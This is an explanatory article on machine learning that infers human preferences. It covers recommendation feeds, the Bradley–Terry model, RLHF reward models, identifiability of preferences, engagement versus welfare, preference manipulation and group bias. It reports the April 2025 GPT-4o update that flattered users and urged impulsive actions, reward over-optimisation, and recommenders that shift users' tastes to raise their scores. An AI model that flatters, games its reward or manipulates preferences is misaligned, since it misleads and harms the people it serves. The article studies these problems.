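# Bias, opacity and accountability in machine learning that infers and acts on human preferences

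## What does it mean for a machine to infer a preference and act on it?

Short-video apps such as TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels choose what to play next by estimating what each viewer wants to see. Most viewers never describe their tastes in detail, so the apps infer them from behavior, above all from how long each video stays on the screen. When someone watches a four-minute video about restoring old furniture to the end, the app treats this as evidence that they want more and shows them more furniture videos. The estimate comes from a preference model, which is any statistical model that predicts which of several options a person would choose or want. Preference models also help train chatbots and guide software that shops on a person's behalf. Researchers have also proposed using them in hospitals to estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

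To select the feed's next video, the company records users' choices, fits a model to the records, and acts on the model's predictions.

A machine that infers preferences first records what people do. TikTok's public introduction to its recommendation system lists among the inputs the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped. A complete watch has counted as a strong signal on TikTok since at least 2020, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about “the algorithm”* (2020). Platforms rely on watch time partly because videos in the feed start automatically, so a click no longer marks a choice, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out. Likes and comments are also rare, whereas every view yields a watch time. Recorded behaviour on a platform, including clicks, likes and watch time, is called engagement.

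Engineers fit a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the records as closely as possible. One of the models behind Facebook's video feed predicts how likely a user is to watch a video for more than 30 seconds. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description the company updated in March 2025, lists some of the evidence: how many videos of similar length the user has watched past the 30-second mark, how long other people spent on this one, and which videos the user left in under three seconds. Recommendation systems use other people's behaviour to fill gaps in one person's record. If two TikTok users have engaged with the same two videos, TikTok's system may predict that a third video that held one user's attention will also hold the other's.

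Systems act on the predictions mostly by ranking content. On Facebook, a lightweight model cuts the available videos to about 1,000, and the system then scores the top 200 for relevance and shows the highest-scoring first. TikTok combines its separate predictions of whether a user will like, share, skip or finish a video into one overall score, and describes a higher score as a closer match to the user's preferences. But the models predict only behaviour, which the company can check against its logs. It assumes that the behaviour expresses a preference, and cannot confirm this from the logs. The ranking also shapes the next batch of records, because it determines which videos the user has a chance to watch.

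The same three steps recur in four kinds of system:

- Feeds observe engagement and choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next.
- Reward models observe people's comparisons of AI outputs and score new outputs, usually in order to train a chatbot.
- Agents and digital twins stand in for one person. A shopping agent observes instructions and past purchases, and buys things. A digital twin, usually a language model that developers have prompted or fine-tuned with material about someone, answers questions as that person would.
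- Predictors of patients' wishes observe such things as earlier treatment choices or survey answers, and estimate which treatment a patient who cannot speak would want. The estimate would go to doctors and to the surrogate, the person who makes medical decisions for such a patient.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

Many people complain about the anger of online debate and still engage with posts that provoke outrage. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to explain why behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people would want on reflection. Suppose a viewer watches angry political clips to the end every evening. Her revealed preference, which an observer infers from her choices, is for angry clips. If she says in a survey that she would like fewer of them, that is her stated preference. Her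 considered preference is what she would want with enough information, time and self-control and, Lazar and colleagues add, a richer set of options than her feed offered. It may match her survey answer, or it may differ from both that answer and her behaviour. For example, she might keep the politics and drop only the clips she watches when she is tired.

Unless a company asks users what they want, its feed can rely only on revealed preferences. Meta asked randomly chosen Facebook users a single question about how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, then compared the answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interests. Those rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users confirmed fewer than half of the videos the rules marked as a true interest, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). A model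 trained on the survey answers improved this to 63.2%, but the survey measures only a stated preference about one video, given moments after watching it. Even a perfect score would leave considered preferences unmeasured, and part of what is missing may be impossible to infer from choices.

### From choices to scores

Fitting a model to choices requires a rule that connects choices with numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every option a score, r. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

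P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the alternatives.

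Fitting reverses this calculation by estimating scores from recorded choices. If people chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. With many options, a computer searches for the scores that make the full set of recorded choices most probable.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only 99 free numbers to describe all 4,950 pairs that a hundred options can form. Its main restriction is that it assumes a single ordering underlies the choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of the model's limits. The model also treats inconsistency as chance. In one standard derivation, an option's appeal at the moment of choice equals its score plus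 a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If someone picks the worse of two answers because the better one was too long to read on a phone, her choice counts as partly random in the model, even if she would make the same choice every time.

### How the scores train a chatbot

A reward model is a preference model that developers train on people's comparisons of AI outputs and then use to score new outputs. A chatbot can produce endlessly many answers, too many to list with their scores, so a neural network calculates each score from the text of the prompt and the answer. An annotator, a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other, more strongly the worse the network's prediction was. The usual penalty is the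 negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice, so a probability of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31, and a probability of 0.27 gives a penalty of 1.31. After enough comparisons, the network can score answers that no annotator has seen.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to change the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human comparisons, and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. At this stage the reward model replaces the annotators and scores far more answers than they could read. It usually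 pools the judgements of many annotators, so it produces one score even where they disagreed. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". If training optimises the reward too far, scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, so developers also limit how far the language model can drift from its starting point.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that the new signals had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update included several other changes, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came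 from the clicks. But a thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way as a long watch time, since users may give one because an answer helped them or merely because it pleased them.

### Two meanings of bias

People who write about preference models use the word "bias" for two different things. Systematic error pushes a model's estimates in one direction and does not average out with more data. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, who work at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, write an observed watch time as a sum:

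watch time = C + P + ε

Here P is the viewer's genuine preference for the video, ε is random noise, and C is everything else that affects watch time, such as the video's length, its popularity and the viewer's habits. Averaging over thousands of views cancels out the noise but not C. Long videos accumulate more watch time whether or not people like them, so a model that fits raw watch time will recommend too many of them, and more views will only reinforce the mistake. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that dividing watch time by the video's length to correct for this can tilt the ranking towards short videos.

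Better corrections exist. Liu and colleagues rank each watch against other people's watches of the same video, and against the same person's watches of videos of similar length. Rankings within a video always average one half, so a video that everybody loves gets the same average as one that everybody merely tolerates, and the comparison within each person's history has to recover the difference. Chang and colleagues at Google fit a separate baseline to the part of behaviour that video length, the viewing session and the viewer's general habits can predict, then use the preference estimate to explain the rest. In a live test on YouTube Shorts, their model raised the company's own main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, so some of the error can be removed, at least by that measure.

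Group bias is systematic error or unequal treatment that differs between social groups. An error about long videos that affects all viewers alike is not group bias, but it would become so if people who read captions in a second language needed longer for each video and the model treated the extra time as a sign of enthusiasm. A model with a small average error can still be biased, because it can be accurate for most people and badly wrong about a few. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, gives several formal tests in its *Glossary*. One of them, equalized odds, requires equal rates of true positives and of false positives across groups. For a feed, this means the model should find the same share of the videos people really want in each group, and wrongly promote the same share of the videos they do not want.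 To run the test, an auditor has to know which videos people really want, and the feed's logs do not record that.

### Seeing an inference, disputing it and answering for it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what a model has learned and why it gives an output. The model's makers, using special tools, may be able to interpret it fairly well even when its users cannot. Contestability is a person's practical ability to see, dispute and correct what a system has inferred about them. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, answer for it and put right any harm it causes. OpenAI accepted such a duty after the GPT-4o update, when it wrote of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

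Suppose the viewer of the furniture video had put her phone down to answer the door. The log still shows four minutes of attention. The feed then shows her more furniture videos, and she watches a few because they are what is on, which seems to confirm the original estimate. In a conventional feed that estimate exists only as numbers inside a model, so she sees the videos but never the words "interested in furniture restoration". She can press "Not interested" on one of them, and TikTok promises to limit similar content. But *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reaction to a single item does not reveal which lasting preference the system inferred, or whether a correction persisted. She cannot dispute an inference she cannot see, and without a dispute the company's records show a satisfied viewer, so nobody there has an occasion to explain the error or a reason to fix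 it. Here the error only gives her a dull evening, but a similar error involving videos about extreme dieting could do much more harm.

With CLEAR, Meta puts some of these inferences into words on Instagram and Facebook, where users can read and delete them. When 393 users rated 7,261 of these inferred interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without any personal interest, as the furniture viewer did. The figures cover only interests that Meta's system had already filtered and selected for display, so the error rate could be higher among the rest. Still, users could recognize this kind of mistake when the inference was stated in plain language.

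Group bias would be harder for users to catch. A viewer who reads captions slowly could correct every wrong interest on her list and never learn that thousands of people with the same first language had to make the same corrections. To find that out, someone has to compare users' records, which the company holds.

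## Can choices alone show what a person wants?

People's past choices are good evidence of what they will choose next, but weaker evidence of what they want. To infer wants from choices, an observer has to assume something about how people act on their wants, and the choices themselves cannot confirm that assumption. The inference faces four problems: opposite preferences can produce identical behaviour, people sometimes act against their own preferences, options differ in many features at once, and a system that keeps measuring preferences can change them.

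Assuming that people's choices show what they want often does little harm. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, works backwards from behaviour to a reward function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is for the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The survey compares this work with the methods economists use for the same task and finds that, in both fields, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Both fields usually choose among them by assuming that people pursue their goals rationally, apart from random disturbances. That assumption is more reasonable for someone driving to work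 than for someone scrolling through videos at midnight.

### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into actions, rationally or not. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Similarly, someone told only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell whether they are 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

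An appendix to the paper describes a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the hand. She calls. At least three explanations fit:

- Alice wants money, and picks the action that she expects to earn the most.
- Alice wants to lose money, but she is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the action that serves her goal worst.
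- Alice wants nothing at all, and has a fixed habit of calling with cards like these.

Watching more hands does not help an observer tell the three Alices apart. If Alice folds a weak hand in the next round, the first Alice is saving money, the second is again failing to lose it, and the third has another habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data about her choices cannot settle what she wants.

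When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Turning the first Alice into the second takes two minus signs, so their programs are almost equally long. The habit's program is also short, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and the habit contains hardly anything else. A sensible account of a real person has to include more, such as which of her choices were mistakes and how bad they were. Simplicity therefore cannot separate the sensible account from its exact opposite, and it probably favours the habit over both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about opposites for any programming language that can express a minus sign with little code.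 They argue only informally that sensible accounts are longer, and they call this claim a conjecture.

We can choose between these explanations of Alice's behavior by adding assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. We can rule out the anti-rational explanation if we assume that Alice usually does what serves her goals, and the explanation that she acts only out of habit if we assume that she cares how the hand ends.

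A more human explanation is consistent with both assumptions. Alice may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win big. She takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls in order to lose. This Alice is rational and has the opposite reward function from the Alice who wants money. An observer could test this explanation by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both hands. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and mostly agree on them, which is why the anti-rational Alice sounds absurd.

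Preference models contain normative assumptions too. The Bradley–Terry model rules out anti-rational people, but it also treats any consistent mistake as a preference. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses the alternative of learning how people turn goals into behaviour from cases where the goal is known. This still requires assuming that people turn goals into behaviour in the same way when their goals are unknown.

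An observer can infer less about what a person wants when making weaker assumptions about how that person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what works, and assumes only that their mistakes become negligible on average over time. An observer can then learn the person's favourite option in each situation, but in general nothing about how they rank the other options. A shopping agent would need that ranking whenever the favourite was sold out.

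The same problem arises with people less strange than the anti-rational Alice. Suppose a diner remembers half of her bad meals as good ones. At a restaurant where 40% of meals are good, she remembers 70% as good (the real 40% plus half of the remaining 60%). She will return exactly as often as a diner with an accurate memory would if 70% of the meals were good. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If both people start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices, for however long, can do no better than guess which one is biased.

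An observer can sometimes tell a biased person from an accurate one by intervening, for example by arranging a run of bad meals at a restaurant. A diner with an accurate memory would soon go elsewhere, while one with confirmation bias, who explains away more bad meals the surer she is that she likes the place, would probably keep coming. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run distinguishes the two if the biased diner is confident enough at the start. But the test requires a company to disappoint its customers on purpose, and it can't detect a diner who forgets some good meals and remembers every bad one correctly, because she reacts to the run just as an accurate diner with the same beliefs would.

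### When impulse does the choosing

Many people finish a bowl of crisps at a party and wish the host had put it somewhere else. A host who judges by their behaviour will refill it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of this problem for online platforms. The platform in the model is trying to make its users better off, but it can observe only how long they stay.

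Each user in the model has two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app and benefits from the videos until it has had enough. The impulsive self only reacts to the video on the screen. If that video hooks it, the next one plays before the deliberate self can decide anything. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a video to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
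- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self wants another.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, the user keeps watching until a video fails to hook her. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, which bring no benefit and still cost W each. Adding the phases together gives

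videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The deliberate self then wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the platform selects increasingly moreish videos that are otherwise no better.

| Chance that a video hooks the user (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
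| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Engagement rises at every step, so the product seems to the platform to be improving steadily until the user suddenly quits. Her sessions are longest, at 15 videos, when p is about 0.91, but her net benefit is then exactly zero. If p rises any further, her deliberate self expects to lose by opening the app, so she stops opening it.

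The platform could not have predicted this from session lengths, because the same increase can leave the user better or worse off. Suppose a change to the feed raises the average session from five videos to nine. If the new videos are more moreish, as in the table, the user's net benefit falls from 10 to 6. But if p stays at zero and the videos keep her deliberate self interested for longer, her net benefit rises to 18.

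Engagement can still be a fair guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement then comes close to maximising welfare. To check these conditions, a platform needs information from outside its session logs. It could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were and compare their answers with their session lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also count how many people visit at all, since the deliberate self decides whether to visit.

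Users can try to correct the system themselves, but doing so takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-selves approach to users who steer an algorithm by withholding engagement. In one of its examples, a person wants calm music while working, but the service profits from long listening. If another kind of music keeps her listening twice as long, she has to turn it down more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm.

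The two-selves model also depends on a normative assumption, that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. Someone could object that people do enjoy their guilty pleasures, and that a person who never acts on her resolutions may not mean them. Neither the model nor the logs can show whether this objection is right. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data cannot reveal second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A person who clicks on celebrity gossip and wishes she didn't leaves the same record as one who clicks on it happily.

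### Predicting behaviour while hoping for something else

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that developers make the same mistake in much of machine learning. They train an algorithm to predict measurable behaviour while hoping that it will identify a mental state they cannot measure. The paper's main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by observing what its owner eats. The pantry predicts eating very well and reliably restocks the milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags, which the pantry gradually replaces with large ones.

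The word "inversion" comes from the physical sciences. A submarine's sonar records only how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what people want from their behaviour also requires a theory that connects the two, but developers tend to leave it out because clicks seem to show preferences directly.

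The problem also arises in medicine, where developers who want to automate the reading of X-rays usually train a model on radiologists' past diagnoses. They want the radiologists' expertise, but the diagnoses also reflect fatigue. Some studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and a model can learn to predict those errors accurately. More data of the same kind would help it predict what tired radiologists write, but wouldn't show which diagnoses they would stand by after a rest.

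Feeds are especially prone to this problem because most of their data comes from quick reactions. A person can click on fifty posts in the time it takes to write one considered comment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that algorithms therefore learn mainly about reactive choices from large behavioural datasets, and these choices can also carry biases against social groups. According to *Behavior Latticing* (2026), recommender systems still usually optimise for clicks, viewing time and likes.

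Platforms can partly solve this problem by comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two disagree, clicks are probably a poor guide to what users want. A platform can also use a small survey to interpret the behaviour of similar users, much as Meta did on Facebook. On search engines, people tend to click on results near the top even when better ones appear lower down. Engineers measured this habit with eye-tracking studies and corrected for it without needing a complete theory of the searcher's mind.

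### Which feature mattered?

Even a calm, rational choice may not show what the person liked. Suppose a viewer always picks short, quiet videos over long, loud ones, and a model accounts for her choices by scoring each video as the sum of weights for its features. If short, quiet videos must score 2 points higher, the model can give 2 points for quietness and none for shortness, the reverse, or 1 point for each. All three options fit her choices perfectly. But if the feed has to choose between a long, quiet video and a short, loud one, the quiet video scores higher under the first set of weights and lower under the second.

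The right data would help here. We could learn a lot from a single choice between those two videos, but feeds do not reliably produce such choices. Creators combine features that tend to succeed together, and the log may leave out the feature that mattered, such as the narrator's voice. A developer can restrict a model to features that people have named, but the model still cannot separate the effects of two features that always appear together.

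Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a recommender that faces this problem. Each of their videos has ten features. Five of them, such as genre and storyline, relate to what the user values, and the other five are tricks, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

exp(−D₁² − D₂²)

where D₁ measures how far the video is from the user's tastes and D₂ how far its tricks are from the ones that work on her. The two distances affect the result in exactly the same way. The recommender learns only whether the user finished the video, so a finish tells it that the total distance was probably small, and nothing about whether the story or the cliff-hanger held her.

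Simulated users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender with full knowledge of both sets of features, and only about 46% of those chosen by one that always picked the video closest to their tastes. But on a scale where zero means that the user would have done equally well elsewhere, the first recommender scored about −2.4 and the second about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas, so these numbers do not estimate what happens on any real platform. They show how a company that compared the two systems by completed views could pick the one that left users worse off.

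### Measuring preferences can change them

Preferences can also change while a system is measuring them. A feed infers what people like from how they respond to what it shows them, and what they see can affect what they like. If a man watches more and more chess videos, the system may have discovered an old interest or created a new one. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system learns continually from its users, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

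Some training methods reward a system for changing what people want. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can gain by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends this. Those tastes may be easier to satisfy perhaps because more content exists for them or the people who have them are more predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to forecast these shifts before a company releases a new recommender.

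Their method starts from logs of what an existing system showed each user and what the user chose. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate her current preferences. An assumed rule, similar to the Bradley–Terry model but for longer lists, converts the estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the logs. The researchers can then connect the network to a recommender that no one has used yet. The recommender offers items, the network simulates a choice, the choice becomes part of the history, and the cycle repeats. After many cycles, the researchers can see where the new system would push people's preferences.

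They also need to decide which shifts are harmful. Carroll and colleagues do not answer this directly but define two "safe" reference points: the preferences a user had at the start, and those she would have developed if the feed had shown her random items. The penalised recommender's score for a chosen item reflects how well it suits her current preferences and both sets of reference preferences. An item that appeals only to tastes the system has created therefore adds little to the score.

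In the main experiment, a recommender trained for long-term engagement without the penalty scored 7.49 on engagement and 6.33 on all three measures together. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, and the total rose to 16.05. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but a company might find it hard to accept. The higher total is partly to be expected, since the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise it. In a more informative test, they trained the recommender on the network's simulated choices, as a company would have to do. Its total was still 15.52, compared with 3.36 for a system trained in the same way without the penalty.

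All the users were simulated, including the "real" ones on whom the researchers tested the method. These users followed a formula from economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold, and the researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable so that the recommender could gain from manipulating them. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce such shifts when they occur, but not how much real feeds change people's preferences. The method also has to assume a rule that connects preferences with choices, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified applies to it too, although its estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong rule.

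Ashton and Franklin object to using the random feed as a standard for natural change. People often welcome a change in their tastes; one of the two, for example, would like to enjoy mushrooms more. A penalty on all unusual shifts would block the welcome ones too. They propose that the system learn users' preferences about their own preferences, which they call meta-preferences, and ask for consent before changing anything. They admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences instead.

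### Are stated preferences any better?

Several of these remedies involve asking people what they want, but people misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Gorman and Armstrong consider both stated and revealed preferences inadequate.

A recent audit shows how much people's choices can differ from their stated interests. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 users, the audit could compare the news categories they had selected in their profiles with the articles they opened. The category a user opened most often was among their stated interests in 77% of cases, but after shuffling the profiles among users at random, Park still found a match in 62% of cases. The chance rate is this high partly because nearly 70% of all clicks went to a single category.

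The audit also compared each user's stated categories with the three they opened most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, a user who stated three interests, only one of which was among her three most-opened categories, would score 0.2. The median score was also 0.2, and the mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled profiles. Stated interests therefore carry information about clicks, but not much beyond the main category.

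The profiles may still have been accurate. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, where a big story can attract people who have no lasting interest in its subject. The logs record which articles people opened, but not whether they read them. Many users also clicked on very little, and the mean overlap was higher, at 0.31, among those with at least ten clicks. The app kept only the latest version of each profile, so some users may have changed their stated interests after the clicks. Park treats stated interests and clicks as separate kinds of evidence and advises platforms not to substitute one for the other.

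It seems right to use both survey answers and clicks, because they go wrong for different reasons. A survey answer may reflect the wording of the question or the respondent's wish to look serious, while a click may reflect an impulse or the position of a headline. Both are more credible if they agree. When they don't, as with many of the Facebook videos in Meta's survey, the company at least knows where to check its assumptions.

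### What uncertain decisions can reveal

Choices can reveal a preference quite precisely under the right conditions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies inverse decision theory, which tries to infer from a series of yes-or-no decisions how a person weighs two kinds of mistake. In the paper's example, an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack can treat someone who does not need it or fail to treat someone who does.

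Let c be the harm of unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the harm of a missed heart attack. If the probability that a patient is having a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected harm of (1 − q)c, and no treatment has an expected harm of q(1 − c). Treatment is the better choice when q is greater than c. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 20% therefore has a c of 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

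An observer can find this threshold only by watching decisions about uncertain cases. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly is not, so an observer cannot learn from clear cases how she weighs the two mistakes. If patients' probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The method can also work for a doctor who ignores some evidence, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer does not know which evidence she ignores, the method may require many more decisions and a further technical condition.

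This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell add assumptions that rule out the competing explanations. They assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which excludes the possibility that she wants to be wrong and acts against her own wishes. They also assume that she minimises expected loss, at least among the rules she considers, and that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is for each set of symptoms. Hospitals can estimate this likelihood from later diagnoses, but a video feed has no comparable record of whether an evening of clips was what the viewer wanted.

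## How does hurried behaviour turn into bias against groups?

A viewer who watches more clips than she meant to mostly harms herself. If she hurries past posts from friends of another race, she also harms them, because the feed may treat her haste as a lack of interest and show her fewer of their posts, even if she has no wish to avoid them. People tend to rely more on stereotypes and gut reactions when they decide quickly, so a model that learns from quick decisions can pick up a prejudice that the same people would reject on reflection.

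*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) presents this idea as a model of clicking and tests it in online experiments and audits of Facebook. In the model, a user's own group is the people who share her race, religion or other salient trait, and the out-group is everyone else.

### A penalty on each click

In the model, u is the value of a post to the user, g is 1 if its author belongs to the out-group and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the user's bias. The probability of a click is

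P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b × g)))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with u in place of the difference between two scores. People may have some bias even when they choose slowly, but the model assumes that b is larger when they choose fast.

Suppose a post has a value of 1 to a user. Without bias, she clicks on it with a probability of 0.73. If the author belongs to the out-group and she takes her time, b might be 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.71. If she is in a hurry and b is 0.4, it falls to 0.65. A system that assumes her clicks reflect only the post's value to her would estimate that value at 0.6, and would rank the post below one from her own group worth 0.7.

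The penalty works as intended only when u is positive. When u is negative, the formula makes her more likely to click on out-group posts she dislikes. For example, a bias of 0.4 raises the probability that she clicks on a post with a value of −1 from 0.27 to 0.35. Subtracting a fixed amount from u would avoid this without changing the main argument.

### Why averaging spreads and magnifies the bias

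A feed has to rank new posts before anyone knows their click rates, so it predicts each rate from the average for similar posts. This can spread a bias to posts and people it did not affect before. Suppose hurried users skip their out-group friends' posts about politics but not those about cooking. If the model has no record of the topic, it lowers its predictions for out-group friends' posts on both. It also pools data from many users, so someone with no bias can receive a ranking that reflects other people's bias. Leaving race out of the data may not help, because a detailed record of what people do online usually contains close substitutes for it.

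Averaging can also make a small bias count for more. Agan and colleagues write a post's click rate as a sum:

click rate = base rate + group gap + x + z

Here x is the effect of features available to the model, such as length, and z is the effect of everything else, such as whether the joke is funny, which the prediction leaves out. Suppose own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average, and both effects follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point for x and 5 points for z. If the feed could rank posts by their real click rates, a random own-group post would rank above a random out-group post about 56% of the time. When the feed ranks by predictions, this rises to about 76%. The average gap is still one point, but it affects the ranking more because predicted click rates vary less from post to post than real ones.

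The same arithmetic would also magnify a gap that reflected what users really want, so researchers need to compare hurried choices with unhurried ones before attributing the gap to haste.

### Choosing films against the clock

Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from a list of 42 and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review and the name of a stranger who supposedly recommended it. The researchers picked names that signal race and gender and assigned them to the films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for some recommenders over others.

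They also randomly assigned each participant to a rushed or an unrushed condition. Rushed participants had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. Unrushed participants had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and used both to rank films for the same set of people, whose choices were in neither training set.

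| Participants | Condition | Own-group advantage in choices (percentage points) | Own-group advantage in the recommender's ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people, racially mixed | Unrushed | 1.4 | about 1 |
| 981 people, racially mixed | Rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The racially mixed sample behaved as the model predicts. People chose about 18% of the films that out-group members recommended, and the additional advantage for own-group recommendations was more than twice as large under time pressure. Among the white men, contrary to the prediction, this advantage was slightly smaller under time pressure, and it did not differ reliably from zero in either condition.

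Even so, both recommenders trained on the white men's choices ranked own-group recommendations higher, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more strongly. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal and enlarge a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. The result could also be partly due to chance. A single trained model ranks the films for every test user, so any chance pattern it learned from the rushed choices would appear in all the rankings and look consistent. But a real feed can learn chance patterns too, and the people it ranks lower lose their audience whether the pattern came from bias or chance.

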